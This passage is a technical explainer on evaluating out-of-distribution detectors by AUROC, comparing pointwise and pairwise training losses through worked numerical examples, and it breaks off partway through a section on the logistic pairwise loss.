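# Training out-of-distribution detectors for AUROC: pointwise and pairwise losses compared

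## Out-of-distribution detectors and what AUROC measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input comes from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained for, called in-distribution (ID), or from a different one. Classifiers need this check because an ordinary classifier assigns probabilities only to the classes on its list, and it can give one of them a high probability even when the input belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a network trained on handwritten digits gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% when the input was random noise.

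Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. AUROC therefore depends on how pairs of inputs are ranked, whereas many training losses are computed on one input at a time. Because of this mismatch, some researchers train detectors on pairs instead, although the case for doing so is not straightforward.

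### From a score to a decision

The chest X-ray classifier in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) outputs 15 probabilities, one for each of 14 abnormalities and one for "no finding". If someone uploads an X-ray of a leg by mistake, the classifier will still output 15 probabilities, but they will be meaningless.

The detector's job is to catch the leg. It computes a score s(x) for each image x, with higher values meaning more OOD-like, and compares the score with a threshold t. If s(x) ≥ t it flags the image as OOD, and otherwise it lets the image through to the classifier. The developers of the chest system set their thresholds using 400 ordinary chest images and no limb images at all. For a score that rises on unfamiliar inputs, they put t at the 95th percentile of the chest images' scores, which means accepting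 a false alarm on about one chest X-ray in twenty. (Their system computes four scores and raises a flag if any of them crosses its threshold, so its overall false-alarm rate on those images could lie anywhere from about 5% to 20%.)

Lowering the threshold makes a detector catch more limbs but also stop more chests, so comparing two detectors at a single threshold is awkward. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that plain accuracy is also misleading when one class is much more common, because always guessing that class scores well. For example, *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, uses a test set of 597 ID photographs of the retina and 14,637 other medical images. A detector that called everything OOD would be 96% accurate on this set.

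### The ROC curve and the count of pairs

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold t, so no single one has to be chosen. For each t, it plots the share of OOD inputs flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of ID inputs flagged (the false positive rate).

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 0, 0, 0 and 0.9, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. Call it detector B. As the threshold comes down, the curve passes through these points:

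| Threshold t | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The area under the curve consists of two rectangles. The first has width 0.25 and height 0.75, and the second has width 0.75 and height 1, so the total area is 0.1875 + 0.75 = 0.9375.

AUROC can also be computed by counting pairs. Four OOD inputs and four ID inputs make 16 pairs. Each of the three OOD inputs at 1 scores higher than all four ID inputs, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. The OOD input at 0.1 scores higher than the three ID inputs at 0 but lower than the one at 0.9, which gives 3 more. In total, 15 of the 16 pairs are correctly ordered, which again gives an AUROC of 0.9375.

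The agreement is no accident. Let the threshold drop past the inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, with m OOD inputs and n ID inputs in all. Passing an OOD input moves the curve up by 1/m, and passing an ID input moves it right by 1/n. Under each rightward step stands a strip of width 1/n, whose height is the share of OOD inputs already passed, which are exactly the ones that outscore this ID input. So the strip's area is the number of correct pairs involving that ID input, divided by mn. Adding up the strips gives

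AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n).

A tie counts as one half because an OOD input and an ID input with equal scores pass the threshold together. The ROC curve then moves diagonally, so half of the corresponding rectangle lies under it.

The right-hand side is the Mann-Whitney (or Wilcoxon) statistic divided by the number of pairs. Its equivalence to the area under the ROC curve needs no assumption about the shape of the two score distributions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the equivalence to radiologists using one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the 2,958 pairs, the reader ordered 2,487 correctly and tied 310. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 2,642 and an area of 0.893.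 Hanley and McNeil estimated a standard error of 0.032 for that area, so a difference of one or two percentage points between detectors tested on a hundred or so inputs may be due to chance.

A detector that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one whose scores carry no information has 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a model to estimate the probability of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and used improbability as the OOD score. On photographs of house numbers the AUROC was 15.8%. A random house number had a higher OOD score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in only about one pair in six, so the model usually assigned the house number a higher probability.

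### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all of them preserves every ordering and every tie, so AUROC does not change. For example, squaring detector B's scores turns the ID scores into 0, 0, 0, 0.81 and the OOD scores into 0.01, 1, 1, 1, and the count is still 15 of 16. A score therefore need not be a probability or have any particular unit.

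A function that is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing never reverses a pair, but it can change AUROC by creating ties. For example, rounding B's scores to whole numbers makes the ID scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and the OOD scores 0, 1, 1, 1. Nine pairs are now in the right order and six are tied, so AUROC falls to (9 + 6/2)/16, or 0.75. A strictly decreasing function reverses every pair and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Scores that are higher for ID inputs, as in some papers, therefore need only a change of sign.

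AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. Replacing each of B's ID inputs with a hundred copies multiplies both the number of correct pairs and the total number of pairs by 100. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, describes this invariance and makes AUROC its main threshold-free metric. The invariance is convenient because nobody knows in advance how many OOD inputs a deployed system will meet, but it means AUROC doesn't show what fraction of alarms are real, which an operator would care about. With the threshold at 0.1, the original B flags four OOD inputs and one ID input, so 80% of its alarms are real. After the copying, AUROC is still 0.9375, but B flags four OOD inputs and 100 ID inputs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are real.

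### FPR95 and AUPR

Two other measures usually appear next to AUROC in results tables. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) responds to the change in the last example. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly OOD, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the proportion of positive inputs in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that proportion. AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, AUROC was 95% whichever class they called positive. AUPR was 89% with ID inputs as the positive class, where a random detector would get 33%, and 97% with OOD inputs as the positive class, where a random detector would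 get 67%.

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold t, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. In the X-ray case, for any of the four scores, it is the share of limb images accepted when the threshold is set at the chest images' 95th percentile. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both use this definition.

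FPR95 also has a second meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *MorphSNN* (2026) uses the same definition. For detector B, both versions are 25%, but changing one of its OOD scores from 1 to 0.2 raises the first to 50% and leaves the second at 25%. The two versions correspond to different points on the ROC curve, so converting one into the other requires the curve itself. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses TPR5, the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs raise an alarm, which equals one minus FPR95 in the first sense.

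### Where the score comes from

Many detectors involve no separate training at all. They take a classifier that someone has already trained on ID data and compute a score from its outputs or its internal features, which is why researchers call them post-hoc. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely class. With the sign turned so that higher means more OOD-like, the score is

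s(x) = −max_c p(c | x).

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score instead. It uses the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x) / T),

where T is a constant, often 1. They give an example of what this can add. A CIFAR-10 network assigned a maximum probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a house number, which is hardly a difference, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. A wider gap does nothing for AUROC by itself, as the previous argument showed. The ranking can change only because the two scores are not increasing functions of each other. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and the largest logit varies from input to input.

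In Liu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the softmax score with energy on the same pre-trained network cut average FPR95 across six OOD test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, the change improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but lowered AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Another group of post-hoc detectors measures distance in feature space, usually in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score fits a centre μ_c to the training features of each class c, together with a covariance matrix Σ, and takes the distance to the nearest centre:

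s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector of the input.

None of these scores directly measures whether an input came from another distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Nothing in the training had rewarded features that separate dogs from cats.

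The alternative is to show the detector some OOD inputs during training. The VUNO study takes the simplest approach, training a network with cross-entropy on labelled retinal and non-retinal images. Hendrycks and colleagues' method, Outlier Exposure, fine-tunes an ordinary classifier on a large auxiliary collection of outliers so that its class probabilities become more uniform on them. These outliers are kept separate from the OOD test data. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8%. Fine-tuning changed the network but not the formula for the score, so a detector with "softmax" or "energy" in its name is not necessarily post-hoc.

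### Pointwise and pairwise losses

Once there are OOD inputs in the training data, somebody has to choose a loss. A pointwise loss is a sum over single inputs:

L_point = Σ_i ℓ(s(x_i), y_i),

where the label y_i is 1 for an OOD input and 0 for an ID input, and ℓ compares the score with its label. Squared error, (s(x_i) − y_i)², is one choice, and cross-entropy is another. A pairwise loss is a sum over pairs:

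L_pair = Σ_i Σ_j φ(s(x_i) − s(z_j)),

where x_i runs over the OOD inputs, z_j runs over the ID inputs, and φ is large when the score difference d = s(x_i) − s(z_j) is negative. The hinge loss, φ(d) = max(0, c − d), falls to zero once the OOD input leads by the margin c.

A purely post-hoc detector doesn't directly involve a choice between pointwise and pairwise losses, because its classifier is trained only to tell ID classes apart, with no OOD inputs to label or pair with ID inputs. Trained detectors use either kind of loss, and some papers use both. Hendrycks and colleagues use a pointwise loss for their classifiers and a pairwise hinge for the image model that had ranked house numbers as more in-distribution than the ID images. Liu and colleagues fine-tune with "squared hinge" terms, but their loss is pointwise, since one term pushes each ID energy below a fixed bound and the other pushes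 each OOD energy above a second fixed bound.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, argue for pairwise losses on the grounds that AUROC, by definition, depends only on the relative order of scores, while squared error and cross-entropy tie each score to an absolute target. They are right about the form of the losses. Adding 5 to every score changes the squared error but not AUROC or any pairwise loss. However, pairwise losses match AUROC only partially, since doubling every score also leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes the hinge loss.

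## How a pointwise loss can improve while AUROC gets worse

Lowering a pointwise loss usually raises AUROC too, because the target for OOD inputs is higher than the target for ID inputs. But the loss can also fall while AUROC gets worse, as an example with just eight scores shows.

### What squared error and cross-entropy reward

The derivative of the squared error (s − y)² with respect to the score s is 2(s − y), so gradient descent pushes OOD scores towards 1 and ID scores towards 0, and pushes harder the further a score is from its target. The derivative doesn't depend on any other input's score, so an ID input at 0.48 gets the same downward push whether every OOD input already scores higher or none does.

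Squared error also pushes an OOD score down if it exceeds 1. In *CSC 311*, a machine-learning course at the University of Toronto, Grosse, Maddison and colleagues (2020) use this as an argument against squared error for classification. With a target of 1, an output of 10 gives a loss of (10 − 1)² = 81, while an output of 0 gives a loss of only 1. This is backwards for AUROC, because raising an OOD input's score can never put a pair in the wrong order.

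Cross-entropy needs a probability, so a model usually produces an unrestricted number z and converts it with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −log σ(z) for an OOD input and −log(1 − σ(z)) for an ID input. Its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − y, which is again the prediction minus the target y and does not depend on other inputs. However, cross-entropy has no overshoot penalty. An OOD input at z = 10 has a loss of about 0.00005, and raising z further lowers it.

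Applying squared error to σ(z) instead of z also removes the overshoot penalty, but it adds a factor of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) to the derivative. This factor is close to zero when z is far from zero in either direction. For an OOD input at z = −10, near the bottom of the ranking, the derivative is about −0.00009, compared with almost −1 for cross-entropy. Training therefore barely corrects this input, even though it may be part of many misranked pairs.

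### Three detectors

Detector B, from the ROC example, scores one ID input 0.9 and one OOD input 0.1, and its other six scores are exactly on target. Detectors A and C both rank every pair correctly, but A's scores are all close to 0.5, and one of C's OOD scores is very large. Losses here are averages over the eight inputs.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
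|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.626 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9375 | 0.2025 | 0.576 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 100 | 1 | 1,225 | not defined |

For A, the four ID inputs contribute 0.45² + 0.46² + 0.47² + 0.48² = 0.8654 to the squared error. The OOD inputs are equally far from their target of 1, so they contribute the same amount, and the mean is 1.7308/8 ≈ 0.216. For B, six inputs contribute nothing and the other two contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, so the mean is 1.62/8 = 0.2025. The cross-entropy of B comes from the same two inputs, each of which adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.303. Both losses are lower for B, although A has the better ranking.

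Small changes can reverse this result. If B's lowest OOD score drops from 0.1 to 0.01, it is still higher than the scores of the three ID inputs at 0, so AUROC stays at 0.9375. But B's squared error rises to 0.224 and its cross-entropy to 0.863, so both losses are now lower for A.

The level and spread of A's scores raise its loss. Replacing every score s with a·s + b, where a > 0, leaves AUROC unchanged, so we can choose the a and b that minimize each loss. For squared error, this is an ordinary linear regression of the labels on the scores. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the minimum is 0.25 × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between scores and labels.

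| Detector | AUROC | Best squared error after rescaling | Best cross-entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.023 | approaches 0 |
| B | 0.9375 | 0.167 | 0.516 |
| C | 1 | 0.212 | approaches 0 |

The best line for A has a slope of about 13. It maps the ID scores to the range −0.15 to 0.24 and the OOD scores to the range 0.76 to 1.15, and A now beats B comfortably.

Rescaling C's scores still leaves its squared error higher than B's. A line that brings the score of 100 down to about 1 has to be nearly flat, so it puts the four ID inputs at 0.424 and the other three OOD inputs at 0.430. The resulting error is 0.212, not much better than the 0.25 that a detector would get by giving every input 0.5.

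Cross-entropy does not have this problem with C. For the last column, z = a·s + b goes through the logistic function. With a = 20 and b = −10, C's ID inputs have z = −10 and its OOD inputs have z = 10 or above, so the average loss is already below 0.0001. The problem with C therefore comes from using squared error on an unrestricted score, and not every pointwise loss has it.

### Calibration explains only part of the disagreement

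Statisticians often split a pointwise loss into a calibration error, which a suitable remapping of the scores can remove after training, and a refinement error, which remains. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reports that the two errors reach their minimums at different times during training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. The paper proposes stopping when the refinement error is lowest and fixing the calibration afterwards. If A and B were two checkpoints of one model, this method would select A, whereas choosing by raw validation loss would select B.

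Refinement error isn't AUROC either, though. Consider two detectors that order eight inputs as follows, from the lowest score to the highest:

- ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, OOD, OOD, ID
- ID, ID, OOD, ID, OOD, ID, OOD, OOD

The detector with an ID input at the very top ranks 12 of 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The detector with mix-ups in the middle ranks 13 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.8125. But the first detector has lower squared error and cross-entropy, even after ideal recalibration, which remaps each detector's scores as well as possible without reversing the order of any two inputs. For the first detector, the remapping assigns 0 to the lowest three inputs and 0.8 to the other five, which gives a squared error of 0.1. For the second, it assigns 0 to the lowest two inputs, 0.5 to the next four and 1 to the top two, which gives a squared error of 0.125. The cross-entropy is 0.313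 for the first detector and 0.347 for the second.

This can happen because AUROC and a pointwise loss penalise mistakes differently. A single ID input ranked above four OOD inputs misorders four pairs, but a pointwise loss can penalise it as one exception in an otherwise reliable group. Swaps between neighbours misorder few pairs, but they can add more to the pointwise loss because they leave the detector no better than chance on several inputs.

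### Why training can move in the wrong direction

These comparisons are between finished detectors, so they don't show whether lowering the loss during training can turn a correct pair into an incorrect one.

If every score could move independently, it could not. Suppose a gradient step on the squared error moves each score a fraction λ of the way to its target. An OOD score s becomes (1 − λ)s + λ and an ID score s becomes (1 − λ)s, so the score difference d of a pair becomes

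(1 − λ)d + λ.

For any λ between 0 and 1, a positive d stays positive. Cross-entropy treats each input independently, but it always raises the OOD score and lowers the ID score, which increases d and helps the ranking.

A network cannot move its scores independently, because the same weights produce all of them. A change that brings six scores closer to their targets may move two others further away. A toy model with a single parameter θ shows this. Its scores equal those of A at θ = 0 and those of B at θ = 1, and change linearly in between. As θ increases, the ID input that starts at 0.48 rises towards 0.9, the OOD input that starts at 0.52 falls towards 0.1, and the other six move to their targets.

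Gradient descent starting from A increases θ, because this reduces the loss on six inputs by more than it raises the loss on the other two. Just before θ = 0.05, the rising score of one ID input overtakes the falling score of one OOD input, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.9375. Both losses keep falling well beyond that point, even though the ranking is no longer perfect. At θ = 0.5, the squared error is 0.159 and the cross-entropy is 0.489, both lower than for A or B.

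### How far AUROC varies at a fixed error rate

The possible size of such discrepancies is easiest to work out for the error rate, the share of inputs that fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The error rate is also pointwise, since each input is judged separately. *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (Cortes and Mohri, 2003) derives the exact mean and variance of AUROC over all rankings with a given number of errors, treating each ranking as equally likely.

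Suppose a detector wrongly flags x of n ID inputs and misses u of m OOD inputs. Reordering the inputs above the threshold, or those below it, changes no decision but does change AUROC. The average over all these orders is

average AUROC = 1 − ½ (x/n + u/m),

which is one minus the mean of the two classes' error rates.

With four ID and four OOD inputs and two errors in total, there are 46 possible arrangements. Their AUROC ranges from 0.5 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.12 and an average of 0.75, the same as the accuracy. AUROC can be 1 despite two errors because the ranking can be perfect while the threshold is in the wrong place. B makes one error of each kind at a threshold of 0.5, and its AUROC of 0.9375 is the highest possible in that case. If its false alarm were at the top of the ranking and its missed OOD input at the bottom, the accuracy would be the same, but AUROC would be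 0.5625.

When the classes are the same size, as here, the average AUROC always equals the accuracy. Cortes and Mohri show that when the classes are unequal, the average still rises with accuracy, but AUROC varies more around that average, and the variation grows with the number of errors. By their formula, the average also depends heavily on which class the errors fall in. On the VUNO test set, a detector that calls everything OOD has an accuracy of 96%. Its 597 errors are all false alarms, and the formula gives an average AUROC of 0.5. If the 597 errors were all missed OOD images instead, the accuracy would be the same, but the average AUROC would be 0.98.

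Cortes and Mohri concluded that algorithms designed to optimize AUROC might do substantially better when classes are uneven and errors are frequent. They tested RankBoost, which combines many simple rules to reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs. On a dataset of yeast proteins, it reached an AUROC of 78.5% with an accuracy of only 45.3%, so a model can rank examples well while classifying them poorly.

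This supports pairwise training less than it may seem to. Training does not pick classifiers at random from all the rankings with a given number of errors, and Cortes and Mohri acknowledge that they assumed equal likelihood for lack of a better assumption. They also mention separate experiments in which AdaBoost, a related algorithm that trains for classification, came close to RankBoost's AUROC. *Does It Pay to Optimize AUC?* (2023) later found that on most test sets, optimising AUROC gave no significant gain over the best standard classifiers. The formulas also concern the error rate, which ignores how far a score is from the threshold. Squared error and cross-entropy use that distance, so the same spread need not apply to them.

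### Corrected and spoiled pairs

For any two versions of a detector, there is an exact account of where a change in AUROC comes from. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give it in terms of pairs that change sides. Write d₀ for a pair's score difference before the change and d₁ for its score difference afterwards. A pair is corrected if d₀ ≤ 0 and d₁ > 0, and spoiled if d₀ > 0 and d₁ ≤ 0. If there are no ties,

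change in AUROC = P(corrected) − P(spoiled).

With ties, the change in AUROC also includes half the change in the share of tied pairs. Going from A to B corrects no pairs and spoils one of 16, so AUROC falls by 0.0625. Rounding B's scores spoils six pairs, but all six become ties, so AUROC falls by 6/16 − 3/16, or 0.1875, which matches the earlier drop from 0.9375 to 0.75.

The identity follows directly from the definition of AUROC, but it shows why looking at individual scores is not enough. Wang and Xiao studied a post-hoc method that moves an input's features towards the regions where the classifier's training examples lie, and records the strongest match with any class along the way. Because the method keeps the maximum, the evidence that an input is ID never decreases, so s(x), which is higher for more OOD-like inputs, falls or stays the same. Lower scores are desirable for ID inputs,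 but OOD scores can fall too. If they fall further than the ID scores, correctly ordered pairs can be spoiled.

This happened in their experiments. They chose the number of steps using a classifier for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the method raised AUROC on held-out validation data from 71.8% to 72.9%. When they applied the same rule to three other image datasets, with three separately trained models for each, AUROC fell in all nine cases. For one CIFAR-10 model, the method corrected the order of 0.57% of pairs but reversed 2.17% that had been correct, so AUROC fell from 89.23% to 87.63%.

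A second result in the paper concerns very small changes. If the scores change smoothly, and the score differences have a well-behaved distribution, then the initial rate of change of AUROC is

(density of pairs at d = 0) × (average rate at which d grows among those pairs).

When scores change only slightly, only pairs that are almost tied affect AUROC, because no other pair can switch order. Wang and Xiao checked this with a different, small adjustment to the scores, in 15 runs over five combinations of dataset and network. In 14 runs, the average change in d among the 5% of pairs closest to a tie had the same sign as the change in AUROC. The average change over all pairs was a poor guide to AUROC. It was positive on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but mean AUROC fell slightly on all three. The changes in AUROC were at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The 14 matches are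 also not independent, because runs in the same setting shared their images.

Wang and Xiao's identity holds for any two sets of scores, including those from two stages of training, although they did not train anything with a pointwise loss. A pointwise loss falls whenever an input's score moves closer to its target, even if that input already ranks correctly against everything in the other class. Such movements correct no pairs, but they can lower the loss by more than it rises from the few movements that put correctly ranked pairs in the wrong order.

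### How far the mismatch claim goes

He and colleagues criticize pointwise losses for their reliance on absolute targets, which they call fragile when the data distribution shifts and "orthogonal to AUROC's relative nature". In one of their molecular tasks, detectors trained with either of two pointwise losses gave ID and OOD molecules heavily overlapping scores, while a detector trained with a pairwise hinge loss separated them.

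"Orthogonal" is too strong if it means unrelated. With independent scores, every sufficiently small gradient step on either loss preserves the order of correctly ranked pairs, and Cortes and Mohri's average AUROC rises with accuracy. A shift that adds the same amount to every score invalidates a fixed threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged, whichever loss the detector was trained with. A shift that affects ID and OOD scores differently can damage the ranking, even after pairwise training.

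The detectors above show that a lower pointwise loss can accompany a lower AUROC, but not that AUROC can fall short of its best value when the loss is as low as possible. On these eight inputs, the lowest possible squared error is zero, which requires a score of 0 for every ID input and 1 for every OOD input, and AUROC is then 1. The toy model loses its perfect ranking at its own lowest loss only because its single parameter cannot produce those scores. A model flexible enough to reach the lowest expected squared error or cross-entropy over the whole distribution also ranks inputs as well as possible, even when ID and OOD inputs overlap.

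## Pairwise losses step by step

The loss that matches AUROC most directly is a count of misordered pairs. Each pair of an OOD input x and an ID input z adds 1 to the count if its score difference d is negative, ½ if d is zero and 0 if d is positive. Dividing the count by the number of pairs gives exactly 1 − AUROC, which is 0.0625 for detector B.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this count. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (Rust and Hocking, 2023) points out that AUROC is piecewise constant in the scores, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. B's one mistake involves an OOD input scored 0.1 and an ID input scored 0.9. Raising the OOD score even to 0.8 does not change the count. The count changes only when the OOD score reaches 0.9, so the gradient at 0.1 is zero even though raising the score far enough would help.

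Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, faced a similar problem with search results. If a user skips the second link and clicks the third, the click suggests that the third is more relevant than the second, but not that either is relevant. Joachims looked for a linear scoring function that violates as few of these preferences as possible. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Joachims therefore minimised an upper bound on the number of violations, a pairwise hinge loss, and called the method the ranking support vector machine. Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2017) also lists earlier work by Herbrich and colleagues from 1999 and 2000. Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, date the first research on maximising AUROC directly to the late 1990s.

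### The hinge loss as an upper bound

With c = 1, the hinge loss max(0, c − d) is 1.8 for a pair misordered by 0.8, 1 for a tied pair, and still 0.9 for a pair correctly ordered by 0.1.

The loss is never less than the pair's contribution to the count. If d is zero or negative, then 1 − d is at least 1, while the count adds at most 1. If d is positive, the count adds nothing, and the hinge loss cannot be negative. Averaging over all pairs gives

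1 − AUROC ≤ mean hinge loss.

A mean hinge loss of 0.1 with a margin of 1 therefore guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.9. For any other margin c, the same bound applies to the hinge loss divided by c. A high hinge loss does not necessarily mean a low AUROC, because correctly ordered pairs also add to the loss when their scores differ by less than the margin.

### One training step

Suppose a training step draws four ID and four OOD inputs, and the network currently gives them detector B's scores. The network scores each input once, and subtracting the scores gives the 16 pairwise differences. In nine pairs, the OOD input scores 1 and the ID input scores 0, so d = 1. These pairs satisfy the margin and add nothing to the loss. The other seven are active.

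In an active pair the loss is 1 − s(x) + s(z). Its derivative is −1 with respect to the OOD score and +1 with respect to the ID score, so gradient descent pushes the OOD score up and the ID score down with equal force. The total push on an input depends on how many active pairs it belongs to:

| Input | Active pairs | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD input at 0.1 | 4 | up, 4/16 |
| each OOD input at 1 | 1 | up, 1/16 |
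| ID input at 0.9 | 4 | down, 4/16 |
| each ID input at 0 | 1 | down, 1/16 |

If the scores could move independently, a step of size 1 would move the misordered pair's scores from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.35 and 0.65. The same seven pairs would still be active, so a second step would move those scores to 0.60 and 0.40, raising AUROC to 1.

Pointwise squared error would also have moved these two inputs towards each other, but it would have left the other six alone because they are already on target. The hinge loss moves those six because each is less than 1 away from an input in the other class.

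In a real network the pushes act on shared weights. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, write the gradient for a batch as the average over pairs of

w(d) × (∇s(z) − ∇s(x)),

where ∇s is the gradient of a score with respect to the network's weights, and w(d) = −φ′(d) is the force with which the loss φ pushes the pair apart. For the hinge loss, w is 1 for active pairs and 0 for the rest.

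He and colleagues prove for a similar loss that a sufficiently small gradient step never reduces a pair's score difference, but the proof covers only a step on that pair alone. When the step averages over many pairs, increasing the difference for some can reduce it for others.

### The three detectors again

With c = 1, the mean hinge losses are as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | Mean hinge loss |
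|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.9375 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

For B, six pairs with d = 0.1 contribute 0.9 each and the misordered pair contributes 1.8, so the mean loss is 7.2/16 = 0.45. Every pair in C has a difference of at least 1, so its hinge loss is 0, even though its score of 100 made its pointwise squared error very large. A still has a higher loss than B, although all its pairs are in the right order, because their differences are between 0.04 and 0.10 and the hinge loss penalizes any difference below 1.

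Stretching A's scores fixes this without changing its AUROC. A's loss drops below 0.45 once its scores are about 7.9 times as far apart, and reaches zero at 25 times, where the smallest difference has grown from 0.04 to 1. B's loss is already as low as stretching can make it, because stretching also increases the loss from its misordered pair.

Changing the margin has the same effect as stretching the scores, since

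max(0, 1 − kd) = k × max(0, 1/k − d).

With a margin of c = 0.04, A's loss is already zero, and B's is 0.0525. The effect of c therefore depends on how widely the network can spread its scores. If the network ends in a logistic function, as in Rust and Hocking's experiments, every score lies between 0 and 1 and d can never reach 1, so with c = 1 every pair always has a positive loss.

If the scale is poorly chosen, pairwise training can fail in the same way as pointwise training. In the one-parameter toy model that moves from A's scores at θ = 0 to B's at θ = 1, no difference between an OOD score and an ID score exceeds 1. The mean hinge loss is therefore 1 minus the difference between the mean OOD score and the mean ID score. This loss falls linearly from 0.93 to 0.45, so gradient descent increases θ and loses the perfect ranking, as it did with squared error and cross-entropy.

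### How hard each loss pushes

Other pairwise losses differ mainly in how the force w(d) varies with d. The table gives w(d) for a badly misordered pair (d = −3), a tied pair (d = 0) and a well-separated pair (d = 3), with a margin of 1.

| Loss | Formula φ(d) | w(−3) | w(0) | w(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−d)) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
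| Squared | (1 − d)² | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^d) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The hinge loss pushes a badly misordered pair no harder than a tied one, and the logistic loss pushes it less than twice as hard. The exponential loss pushes it 20 times as hard as a tied pair, so a few extreme pairs can dominate a step. The squared loss has a negative force for well-separated pairs, so it pulls them back together. For detector C, the squared loss averages 2,450, almost all of it from the pairs with d = 100.

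Chen and colleagues compare all of these except the sigmoid and favour the squared hinge. It is the only one of the five that has zero gradient for well-separated pairs and, for the rest, a gradient proportional to how far the pair falls short of the margin. This helps when badly misordered pairs are real mistakes. But if an ordinary ID image ends up among the training outliers by accident, the detector may rightly give it a low outlier score, and the squared hinge will then produce a large gradient to raise it.

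*Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* (Zhu, Wu and Yang, 2022) includes the sigmoid loss in its tests. Multiplying d by a large constant makes this loss an almost exact count of misordered pairs. But the gradient nearly vanishes for badly misordered pairs, which is also the problem with using the count itself.

None of these losses is lower for A than for B at the original scale. Even the logistic loss averages 0.66 for A and 0.49 for B.

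### The logistic loss and β

He and colleagues train their molecular detectors with a logistic loss that has an extra constant β > 0:

φ(d) = log(1 + e^(−βd)).

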